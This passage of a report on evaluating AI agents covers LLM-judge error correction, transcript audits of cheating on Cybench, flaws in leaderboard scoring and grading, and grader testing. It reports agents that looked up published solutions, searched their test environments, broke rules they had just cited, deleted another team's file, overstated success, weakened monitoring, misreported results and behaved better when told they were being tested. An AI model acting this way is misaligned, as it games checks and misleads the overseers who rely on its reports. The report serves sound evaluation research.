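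*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 as an example, which makes the denominator 0.6.

| Observed pass rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 84% | 90% |

With this judge, an agent that never succeeds still gets a pass rate of 30%.

The precision of the corrected rate depends on how many runs people have labelled. If the labelled sample contains m₀ failed runs and m₁ successful ones, and the judge grades n other runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

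[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)²

Suppose the judge in the example passes 50% of a very large number of runs, and people have labelled 100 failed and 100 successful ones. The first term is then close to zero, but the corrected rate of 33% still has a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. Grading more runs with the judge won't narrow that margin. The evaluator needs more human labels, mainly for failed runs, because uncertainty about a contributes most of the variance.

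The web-agent audit's figures imply that the judge wrongly passed about 0.5% of failed runs and wrongly failed about 17% of successful ones. The judge passed 37.8% of all runs, which the formula corrects to about 45%. But this estimate depends heavily on the finding that 3 of the 30 runs both graders marked as failures had actually succeeded. Uncertainty in that count alone means the success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 55%.

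*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a case in which the denominator was too small for a useful correction. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, with a 95% interval that included zero. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by about 11.

When the study used shared error rates to compare the two models on biology, one corrected estimate ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one when the models' denominators differed enough.

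An alternative, PPI++, starts with the success rate in a human-labelled sample of the model's runs. It then adds λ times the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the model's runs and its pass rate on the labelled ones. The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ performed better in the simulations, but it requires a new labelled sample for every model.

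The correction can't help with a gate that passes everything. In the second batch, the ordering agent's gate passed all 100 conversations, though people found 23 defects. If its operators had applied the correction to that batch, using the 22% detection rate from the first batch and assuming no false alarms, then q = 1, a = 0.78 and b = 0, and the formula would have given a success rate of exactly 100%.

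## Transcript audits: passes obtained by cheating on Cybench

Cybench is a benchmark of hacking puzzles from past competitions. Each puzzle contains a secret string, called the flag, that competitors find by breaking a cipher or exploiting a software flaw. The agent submits a string, and the grader checks whether it matches the flag.

Exact matching suits this task because a flag has one correct spelling and is very hard to guess. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, found that agents often tried to guess flags and never succeeded. A pass therefore establishes that the agent obtained the flag, but not how. Competitors and organisers often publish solutions after a competition, and string comparison can't distinguish an agent that broke the cipher from one that copied the answer from a website, because both submit the same string. On SWE-Lancer,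 a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

An evaluator can tell such runs apart by auditing the transcripts. A person or a model reads the whole record of a run and compares what the agent did with a written definition of a legitimate solution.

### Defining cheating

Hamin and Edelman of CAISI say an agent cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says an agent cheats when it tries to reach the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's definition therefore includes failed attempts, while CAISI's requires the agent to solve the task.

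*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit of Cybench so far, carried out at the security company Dreadnode, and defines cheating in more detail. An agent cheats if it looks online for a published solution, even if it finds nothing, or searches its own test environment for the answer. Reading documentation or researching a general technique is legitimate.

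### The Dreadnode audit

Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models from seven developers 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The agents could run programs and search the web, and each run ended after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Every model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard instructions told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution elsewhere. The severe instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that the evaluators were monitoring the run and would fail the agent for any of them.

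A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript. In early trials it had overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111, so a program also searched each transcript for suspicious patterns. When the two disagreed, the judge reconsidered the case, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. Cheating that both the judge and the program missed usually went undetected. Kouremetis and colleagues don't give an error rate for the whole procedure.

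They excluded 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 stopped without attempting the tasks, all under the standard instructions.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Legitimate solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

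The legitimate solve rate is the share of runs that passed with no sign of cheating. At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, didn't pass any tasks.

It is debatable whether the baseline runs count as cheating, since the agents had a search tool and weren't forbidden to use it to find solutions. A security professional given the same task might well look for a published solution first. But Cybench is supposed to measure whether an agent can find and exploit a weakness by itself, and a pass based on someone else's solution isn't evidence of that. Passes from memorised patches on SWE-bench have the same problem.

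### What a clean solve rate measures

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and solve rate to cheating. They describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold, because it passed ten tasks but only two without cheating. But cheating on a task doesn't show that the agent was unable to solve it. Under the standard instructions, for example, GPT-5.4 passed 11 tasks, nine of them without cheating.

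Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline but cheated on 11 of them. Under the standard instructions, it passed 20, all without cheating. Its baseline pass rate was therefore a good estimate of what it could do without cheating, even though most of the baseline passes were not evidence of that ability. Ranked by passes without cheating, it came eighth at baseline and first under the standard instructions.

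The same correction applies to the average of the 21 models other than Grok 4.20. Their baseline pass rate was 42.4% and their solve rate was 26.9%, but under the standard instructions they solved 36.0% of the tasks cleanly. The baseline pass rate therefore overestimated what they could solve honestly by about six points at most, assuming the audit caught nearly all the remaining cheating and the models didn't just have better luck the second time.

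Cheating did make the difference on the hardest tasks. On three of them, agents passed 20 times under the baseline instructions and cheated in all 20 of those runs. Across all three sets of instructions, only one of 195 runs on these tasks passed without detected cheating, so agents could have earned few if any of those 20 passes honestly.

Published scores often don't distinguish clean passes from those obtained by cheating. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described Cybench as "saturated", with a pass rate close to 100%. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, the system card relied on unaudited results. In their baseline runs, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 tasks, 15 of them cleanly.

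### What the instructions changed

Telling agents not to cheat takes almost no effort and removed most of the cheating, but eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating under the severe instructions. In seven runs under those instructions, the agent referred to the rule in its visible reasoning and then broke it. One of these agents found a published solution and wrote that it shouldn't read the solution. About 80 messages later, after more failed attempts of its own, it read a published solution.

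The instructions reduced the number of runs that cheated by searching the web from 161 to 25, but the number that cheated by searching the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the test environment only when given the severe instructions, which forbade it. Kouremetis and colleagues take this as a sign that instructions may redirect some cheating, though an increase of five runs is weak evidence.

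The paper also reports no measurable downside to the instructions. This is true on average, but Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks cleanly under the standard instructions and only 14 under the severe ones. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, and even without cheating, 18.9% of results changed from one set to another. The paper therefore advises ignoring differences of up to four tasks for a single model. A drop of six is slightly larger than that, but with 22 models tested, one such drop could still be chance.

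### Why earlier audits found so little

CAISI had published a much lower figure for Cybench in November 2025. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, also reports a much lower figure. They used a tool called Meerkat, which groups similar transcripts and has a model search the groups for violations.

| | CAISI | Stein and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues (baseline) |
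|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with cheating | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| Share of all runs | 0.3% | Not given | 15.4% |
| Share of passes | Not given | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| What counts | The agent solved the task by cheating | The agent solved the task by cheating | The agent passed and tried to cheat at some point |
| Reading | A model searched old transcripts, and people checked its findings | A model searched groups of old transcripts, and people checked its findings | A model and a program checked every transcript, and a person settled disputes |

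Part of the difference arises because the two percentages have different denominators. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, while the 37.1% is a share of passes. The comparable share of all runs is 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure. As shares of passes, the two results differ by a factor of 11.

The wider definition explains some of the gap. A run in which the agent searched for a solution, found nothing and then solved the puzzle honestly would count in the last column but not in the others. Kouremetis and colleagues don't say how many of the 78 passes were of this kind. But the 20 passes on the three hardest tasks almost certainly depended on cheating. These alone make up 9.5% of all baseline passes, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. The choice of tasks may explain more of it, since CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks and Dreadnode used only those of medium difficulty.

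The models also differed. CAISI's transcripts came mostly from older models, and the four cases of cheating it found came from its two most capable ones, three from GPT-5 and one from o3. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model in both audits, and neither found it cheating. This agreement is weak evidence about the two methods, because the model passed only two of its 69 Dreadnode runs.

Internet access probably matters more. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's had tools for searching the web and reading pages. Of the 167 baseline runs with cheating, 161 involved the web. If those agents had lacked internet access and had not turned to other methods, they might have cheated in as few as 15 runs, or 3%.

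Instructions could have had a similar effect. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations' default settings may already have discouraged cheating. Under their severe instructions, 5.9% of passes involved cheating, and chance could explain the difference from 3.4%.

AISI's results also suggest that the set-up matters a lot. Its security tasks have a defined scope and rules, and a model monitored the transcripts for attempts to cheat. All five models AISI tested cheated at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, including those for three models that Dreadnode also tested.

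| Runs with an attempt to cheat | AISI | Dreadnode, baseline | Dreadnode, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 4.3% |

The lower rates can't be attributed entirely to the rules, because the tasks were also different. Since the models were the same, though, newer models alone don't explain Dreadnode's high baseline figures.

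How closely the auditors read is the hardest factor to measure. CAISI calls its figure a lower bound and says its tool may have missed cases. Stein and colleagues' tool gives less attention to groups of transcripts that look harmless. In their hard test on a different problem, spotting misuse spread over many conversations, GPT-5.4 did better than chance in one of ten attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and in five of ten at its highest. Measuring how much close reading matters on Cybench would require running all three procedures on the same transcripts, and nobody has published such a comparison.

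### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose an audit of 60 passes finds no cheating. If the auditor never misses a case, the rate of cheating could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, the same limit as for 60 passes in a row in the section on repeated runs. If the auditor catches only half of the cases, the limit rises to 9.7%. If nobody knows what share the auditor catches, the audit can't set an upper limit. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many cases it missed, and still treats its rates as lower bounds.

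Reading a small sample gives even less assurance. If 3.4% of passes involve cheating, someone who reads 20 of them at random has about a 50% chance of seeing none. CAISI recommends using models to help review transcripts because spot checks can miss rare behaviour.

Even an audit that misses nothing applies only to the conditions of the test. Agents without internet access can't have looked up solutions online, so a clean audit of their runs doesn't show whether they would do so if they had a search tool.

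Audits can also find cheating by people. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Stein and colleagues found that the top entry's developers had given the agent notes containing correct answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of the affected runs with those of the next-best entry that used the same model, the top entry's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and its rank fell to 14th.

### Cheating rates of current models

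Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives cheating rates for 20 models. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

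| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a 7.5-point difference in one scenario would be enough to produce the gap between the two GPT-6.2 models. The larger gaps are much harder to attribute to chance. These rates aren't comparable with the Cybench figures, because the tracker uses ordinary tasks and counts harmful shortcuts unrelated to finding an answer.

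A low rate in a test may also not carry over to real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt agents into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from one environment. If Fable 5.2 also recognises tests when the prompt doesn't identify them, its measured rates will be too low.

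### Reading real coding sessions

Sessions with real users avoid this problem because they aren't tests. They also have no answer key, so reading the transcript is often the only way to grade them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a model judge to read about 8,600 coding sessions. The study was done for Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for analysing transcripts. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

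The judge looked for agents that overstated their success or that weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission. It classed a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
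|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakened monitoring or review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The rate of around 2% for each behaviour in Zhang's summary applies only to SWE-chat. Over both collections, the rate of severe overstatement is about 1.1%. The difference between the collections could come from the users, the projects or the models, and Zhang can't separate these causes because each model worked on a different set of sessions. Zhang designed the judge mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it may well have missed some.

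These rates are far below the 35.6% of failed τ²-bench runs in which agents falsely reported success. But that figure covers only failed runs and includes every false report, however mild.

### What a transcript leaves out

An auditor can judge only what the harness recorded. When an agent runs a program, the transcript may contain the command and its output but not everything the program did. It also doesn't show whether the model recalled a solution from memory. The Cybench tasks in Dreadnode's study date from 2022 to 2024, so a model may have memorised some of their solutions, and a run that reproduces one would count as honest in the legitimate solve rate.

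The agent's reasoning is often missing too. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote anything about the actions that AISI classed as cheating.

When an agent does give a reason, it may not be the real one. When AISI asked models afterwards about suspicious actions, the models didn't consistently admit to them, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules. The transcript can't show whether they did, so AISI uses "cheating" to describe what a model did, without assuming that it meant to deceive.

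An agent's description of its own work can mislead an auditor in the same way. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had flagged, the agent's plausible explanations made the flags look like grader errors. Comparing the explanations with the code showed that the agent had misreported the numbers its solutions used.

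## Single scores: the HAL and τ²-bench leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks agents by a single number, so its designers have to decide how to combine many verdicts into one. The simplest rule scores each run 1 or 0 and averages the scores over the tasks. For tasks with several graders, Anthropic describes binary scoring, in which every grader must pass the run, and weighted scoring, in which the combined score must reach a threshold. It also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

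How a benchmark combines the scores from individual runs can change the ranking. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 tasks that require both a graphical desktop and a command line. It scores each run from 0 to 1 and reports both the average score and the share of runs that score at least 0.8.

| | Runs scoring at least 0.8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 0.466 |
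| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 0.223 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.9% | 0.318 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but GPT-5.5 reached the threshold on 38 tasks and GPT-5.4 on only 26. Qwen earned much more partial credit than Gemini but completed one task to Gemini's two. The threshold is more useful to someone who needs finished work, and the average is more useful to a developer tracking progress on tasks the agent can't finish yet.

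### Two agents that score 80%

Suppose a shop tests two agents on five tasks. Each task has five equally weighted criteria: do what the customer asked, follow the shop's procedure, answer the customer's questions, file a note, and leave all other data alone. The first agent never files the note but does everything else correctly. The second agent does four tasks perfectly, and in the fifth it meets the first four criteria but deletes other customers' records.

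| Scoring rule | Agent that omits the notes | Agent that deletes records once |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted score | 80% | 96% |
| Average weighted score, with zero for any deletion | 80% | 80% |
| Share of tasks that meet every criterion | 0% | 80% |
| Share of tasks that score at least 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

In the weighted sum, deleting the records lowers the score no more than forgetting one note, because the agent still gets credit for the other four criteria. The second agent would score below the first only if the last criterion had more than 5/9 of the total weight. If the second agent deleted records in only one of 50 tasks, the criterion would need about 93% of the weight.

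A zero rule sets a run's score to zero if the run contains a serious violation. Under this rule, both agents score 80%. Good work can no longer offset the violation within a run, but four perfect runs still offset it in the average. To prevent that too, the shop would have to reject any agent that deletes records even once.

Li and colleagues give a run zero if the judge finds a shortcut, such as a fabricated screenshot or a hard-coded result. Otherwise, the run gets the lower of its average across eight ratings and a score for the files it produced. A run with an average rating of 0.9 and a file score of 0.5 gets 0.5, rather than the 0.7 a plain average would give. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when only the outcome was graded, and 33.3% under the full procedure. Some of that drop may come from the judge's closer reading of the run rather than from the zeros for shortcuts.

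Zero rules magnify the effect of false alarms on scores. Suppose a check for violations wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. These errors lower a flawless agent's average score by one percentage point if the check is one of five equally weighted criteria, but by five points if every flagged run scores zero.

Most of the zeros a judge gives for violations can be wrong when violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs contain a violation and the judge catches 90% of them, it correctly gives 18 runs a zero. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 clean runs, another 49 get a zero, so 73% of the zeros are wrong. Rejecting an agent after a single flag would be even worse, since at the same 5% rate a flawless agent would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 runs. Li and colleagues require high-confidence evidence before the judge sets a score to zero, which reduces false alarms but may miss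 more violations. In the example, a person could review all 67 flagged runs before any zero counted.

### Runs that the grader never saw

Even a carefully chosen scoring rule produces unreliable scores if the harness doesn't apply it to every run. Princeton researchers created the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) partly to prevent such errors. Its shared harness is meant to eliminate common implementation bugs, and the researchers tested it with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks.

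HAL ran τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one meant for many kinds of task (Generalist). In HAL's table, *TAU-bench Airline*, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting scored 56% with Tool-Calling and 18% with Generalist. Across the nine models that HAL ran with both scaffolds, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that a general-purpose agent is much worse at customer service.

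*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* traces the gap to how runs ended. τ-bench grades a run only if it formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist agent often did its work, sent one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop marker, so the grader never ran and the harness recorded a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist runs.

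The audit found this without running any agent or calling any model, because HAL publishes encrypted archives of its runs and a script to decrypt them. The grader left a copy of the reference solution's actions in the agent's record, as the first section described, and that copy shows the grader ran. The audit extracted the agent's own tool calls from the raw model outputs and matched them with the recorded actions. Any actions left over came from the grader. A run with no such copy and no positive score never reached the grader.

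The ungraded runs were then graded by replaying the agent's own calls in τ-bench's simulated database and applying the benchmark's usual rule. This raised the Generalist's accuracy from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed, because the grader had already scored nearly all its runs. The table shows five of the nine models.

| | Tool-Calling, all runs graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
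|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |

The overall tie is an average across nine models. Generalist still trails with seven of them, mostly by a few points, but its leads of about ten points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset those deficits. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist runs, so the small gaps could be chance.

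Most of the improvement comes from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, so the new passes are weak evidence of ability. The comparison between scaffolds is still fair in one sense, because Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's accuracy rose less, from 28% to 33%. In all 23 ungraded runs that passed those tasks, the agent had made the required change, so the leaderboard had recorded completed tasks as failures.

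### Costs, records and re-grading

HAL also reports what each agent's model calls cost, but many of the listed costs were twice the real ones. Its logging software recorded some calls twice, once in a wrapper and once in the model provider's own client, and HAL added the identical token counts from both entries. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct total and 46 had the correct one. The leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning with Tool-Calling at $149.98, but the run had cost $74.99.

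HAL doubled the costs of some runs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the provider. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs with one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two cost about half of what HAL reported. HAL plots accuracy against cost to show which agents give the best results for the money. The uneven doubling changed the shape of that plot and could change the agents' order by cost, which doubling every cost would have preserved.

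The grader's actions in the agents' records cause a different problem, because other researchers use these records to study behaviour or train models. When the audit replayed the recorded actions as stored, the result matched the recorded score in 70% of the runs whose reference solution had at least two steps. Removing the grader's actions first raised this to 92%. Removing only the last actions isn't enough, because when an agent transferred the customer to a human, the harness added a closing message after the grader had run, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the record.

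The audit's first version also made this mistake. It counted a run as graded only if the reference actions came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 graded Generalist runs. The error was corrected in November 2026.

The problem on τ²-bench was re-grading. The benchmark has a command that applies a newer grader to saved runs so that old and new scores are comparable. The effects of re-grading depended on the set of tasks.

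- **Banking:** Sierra had announced that a new release would change the scores. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- **Airline:** A release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks, but its notes didn't warn that scores would no longer be comparable. The new criteria changed the verdict on 77 of 800 saved runs and reversed the order of two models.
- **Telecom:** Re-grading lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points. One fell from 99% to 17%.

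The telecom scores fell because of a faulty check. Some saved runs came from a solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The command detected this mode by looking for a specific agent name, but the four files used a slightly different one. So it rebuilt the simulation without the tools on the customer's phone, and every replayed call to those tools returned "not found". The command printed a warning for each call but no error, then graded the incomplete result and reported a score. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

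### Proposed checks and the maintainers' response

None of these faulty numbers looked impossible, and the components that produced them mostly worked as intended. The audit proposes checks that would have exposed each error.

| Error | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ungraded runs stored as failures | Publish the share of runs that reached the grader |
| Double-counted costs | Add up only top-level calls, and publish how much larger the total over all entries is |
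| Grader's actions in the agent's record | Label each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's |
| Faulty re-grading | Name the grader version, publish the changes for each task, and stop if too many replayed calls return something different |

It also recommends putting a list of known errors inside each archive, because a notice on a website doesn't reach someone who has already downloaded the data.

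HAL's maintainers learned of the three errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October they had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard. On the airline page, they now describe the Generalist scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with the Tool-Calling scores. But they left the archives unchanged, and by early November they had not recalculated the costs. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied by then, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval. Version 2.0.0 of τ²-bench does list old and new results on separate tabs, with a warning against comparing them.

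According to the audit, other leaderboards are likely to have similar errors because many have harnesses that work the same way. That is plausible, but the audit covered only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common the errors are.

### One task mix, one harness, one grader version

A score shows an agent's average performance on one set of tasks, in one harness and under one version of the grader, provided every run reached the grader. Changing the tasks, the harness or the grader version can change the score even if the model stays the same.

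Errors in a few tasks can favour some models over others, rather than making the tasks harder for every model. According to Anthropic, METR found several tasks whose instructions gave a target score but whose graders required a higher one. For example, if the instructions ask for 90% accuracy and the grader passes only results above 90%, an agent that stops at exactly 90% fails, while one that ignores the target and continues to 93% passes. Anthropic says that this penalised models such as Claude for following instructions, but doesn't report how much the scores changed.

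The tasks belonged to METR's time horizon benchmark, which summarises an agent's performance in one number. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

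In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to the benchmark, removed 15 and updated 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, though the announcement doesn't mention the stated targets. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most such changes to the new tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

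The analysis also affects the estimated horizons. When METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The type of task matters far more. In a discussion of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for its main tasks.

Differences in the harness can be almost as hard to spot. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that AI companies published with new models in September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus 5 scored higher in both tables, but someone who compared Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 with Meta's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would get the order wrong.

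Matching scores in different tables can also mislead, because they may come from a single measurement. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic and Google both listed Opus 5 at 75.4%, while Meta listed it at 68.3%. Google had copied its figure from Anthropic.

### One number or a profile

Single numbers remain useful despite these problems. Separate measures often don't settle which agent to buy or whether a new version is good enough to release. If two agents differ on four unrelated measures, the chance that one of them leads on all four is one in eight. Tracking trends also requires a measure that stays the same over time. METR used its time horizon measure to compare models from 2019 to 2025 and estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months.

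A single number also loses little information if its components rise and fall together. Podivilov and colleagues used a quality index that averages six scores. Across 15 systems, each score had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.99 with the index, partly because the index includes that score. The five scores from model judges may also share biases. The sixth, from formal checks such as tests, had the lowest correlation.

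Dividing each score by the index shows differences that the average hides. Relative to their overall quality, agents that did better on the formal checks tended to be less pleasant to work with (correlation −0.74). The sample is only 15 systems, and some negative correlation is unavoidable because the divided scores always add up to the same total. Still, a developer might well want to know which of the two strengths an agent has.

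A time horizon hides variation between tasks in the same way. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a user's work resembles the tasks it always failed, the agent will probably fail at that work too, even though its horizon suggests it would succeed about half the time.

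Profiles report such differences separately. Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. An accuracy ranking would have shown only the gains in capability. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* now has a column for each of these four properties alongside accuracy.

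*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile for each agent that a financial institution uses. The profile states how independently the agent may act, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The institution sets minimum results, called floors, before testing. The profile keeps the measures separate, and the institution can't issue one for an agent that fails a safety floor, however good the agent's average is. In the earlier example, a floor against deleting records would block the second agent, while the first could still get a profile that lists its missing notes.

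Even this proposal includes a headline number, but that number describes the strength of the evidence rather than the agent's performance. Level 1 means the institution only asserts a claim, level 2 that it has tested the claim itself, and level 3 that an independent assessor has tested it. Each of the profile's four parts has its own level, and the headline is the lowest of them. If three parts are at level 3 and one is at level 1, the headline is level 1, whereas an average would be 2.5 and would hide the untested part.

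The main drawback is that two profiles don't show which agent is better, because each institution tests the agent in its own environment. Hsu and colleagues leave comparisons to an additional test in a shared environment, which they expect to be the most expensive part. A floor is also a zero rule for the whole agent, so it has the same risk of false alarms. The proposal is a working draft and has no measured error rates.

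A leaderboard could provide much of the benefit by printing a few more numbers beside each score. It would list the shop's two agents as "80%, all runs graded, no deletions" and "80%, all runs graded, one deletion".

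## Testing the grader itself: CVE-Bench and CoworkerBench

Most of the grading faults described so far were discovered after the benchmark had produced scores. An evaluator can catch some of them earlier by testing the grader on runs whose correct verdicts are known.

One of these should be a reference solution, which must pass. If it fails, either the grader is faulty or nobody could complete the task. Others should be negative controls, which must fail. The simplest is an empty run, in which the agent does nothing. A random run of arbitrary actions or guesses should also fail, except on tasks with so few possible answers that guessing sometimes works. On those tasks, its pass rate is the baseline an agent has to beat. The most demanding controls are runs with a known fault.

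Software engineers have tested their tests this way since the 1970s. In mutation testing, they put small errors into a working program and count how many of the broken versions the tests catch, much as SWE-ABS did with faulty patches.

The table shows how two graders of the refund task would do on six such runs. One grader looks up order 17, and the other compares the whole database with the correct one.

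| Control run | Correct verdict | Lookup of order 17 | Whole database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution (run A) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correct refund by another route | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Empty run | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refund on the wrong order (run D) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Correct refund, extra cancellation (run E) | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail |
| Correct refund, no identity check (run B) | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |

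Both graders judge the first four runs correctly. The second run is needed because a grader that accepts only an exact copy of the reference solution would also judge the first run correctly. Each faulty run should differ from a correct one only in its fault. Otherwise the grader might fail it for an unrelated reason, a problem that paired discrimination addresses.

### Two faulty checks in CVE-Bench

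Zhu and colleagues tested their checklist on CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped build. In this benchmark, agents attack web applications with real security weaknesses, and an agent passes if it achieves one of several listed goals, such as taking the site down.

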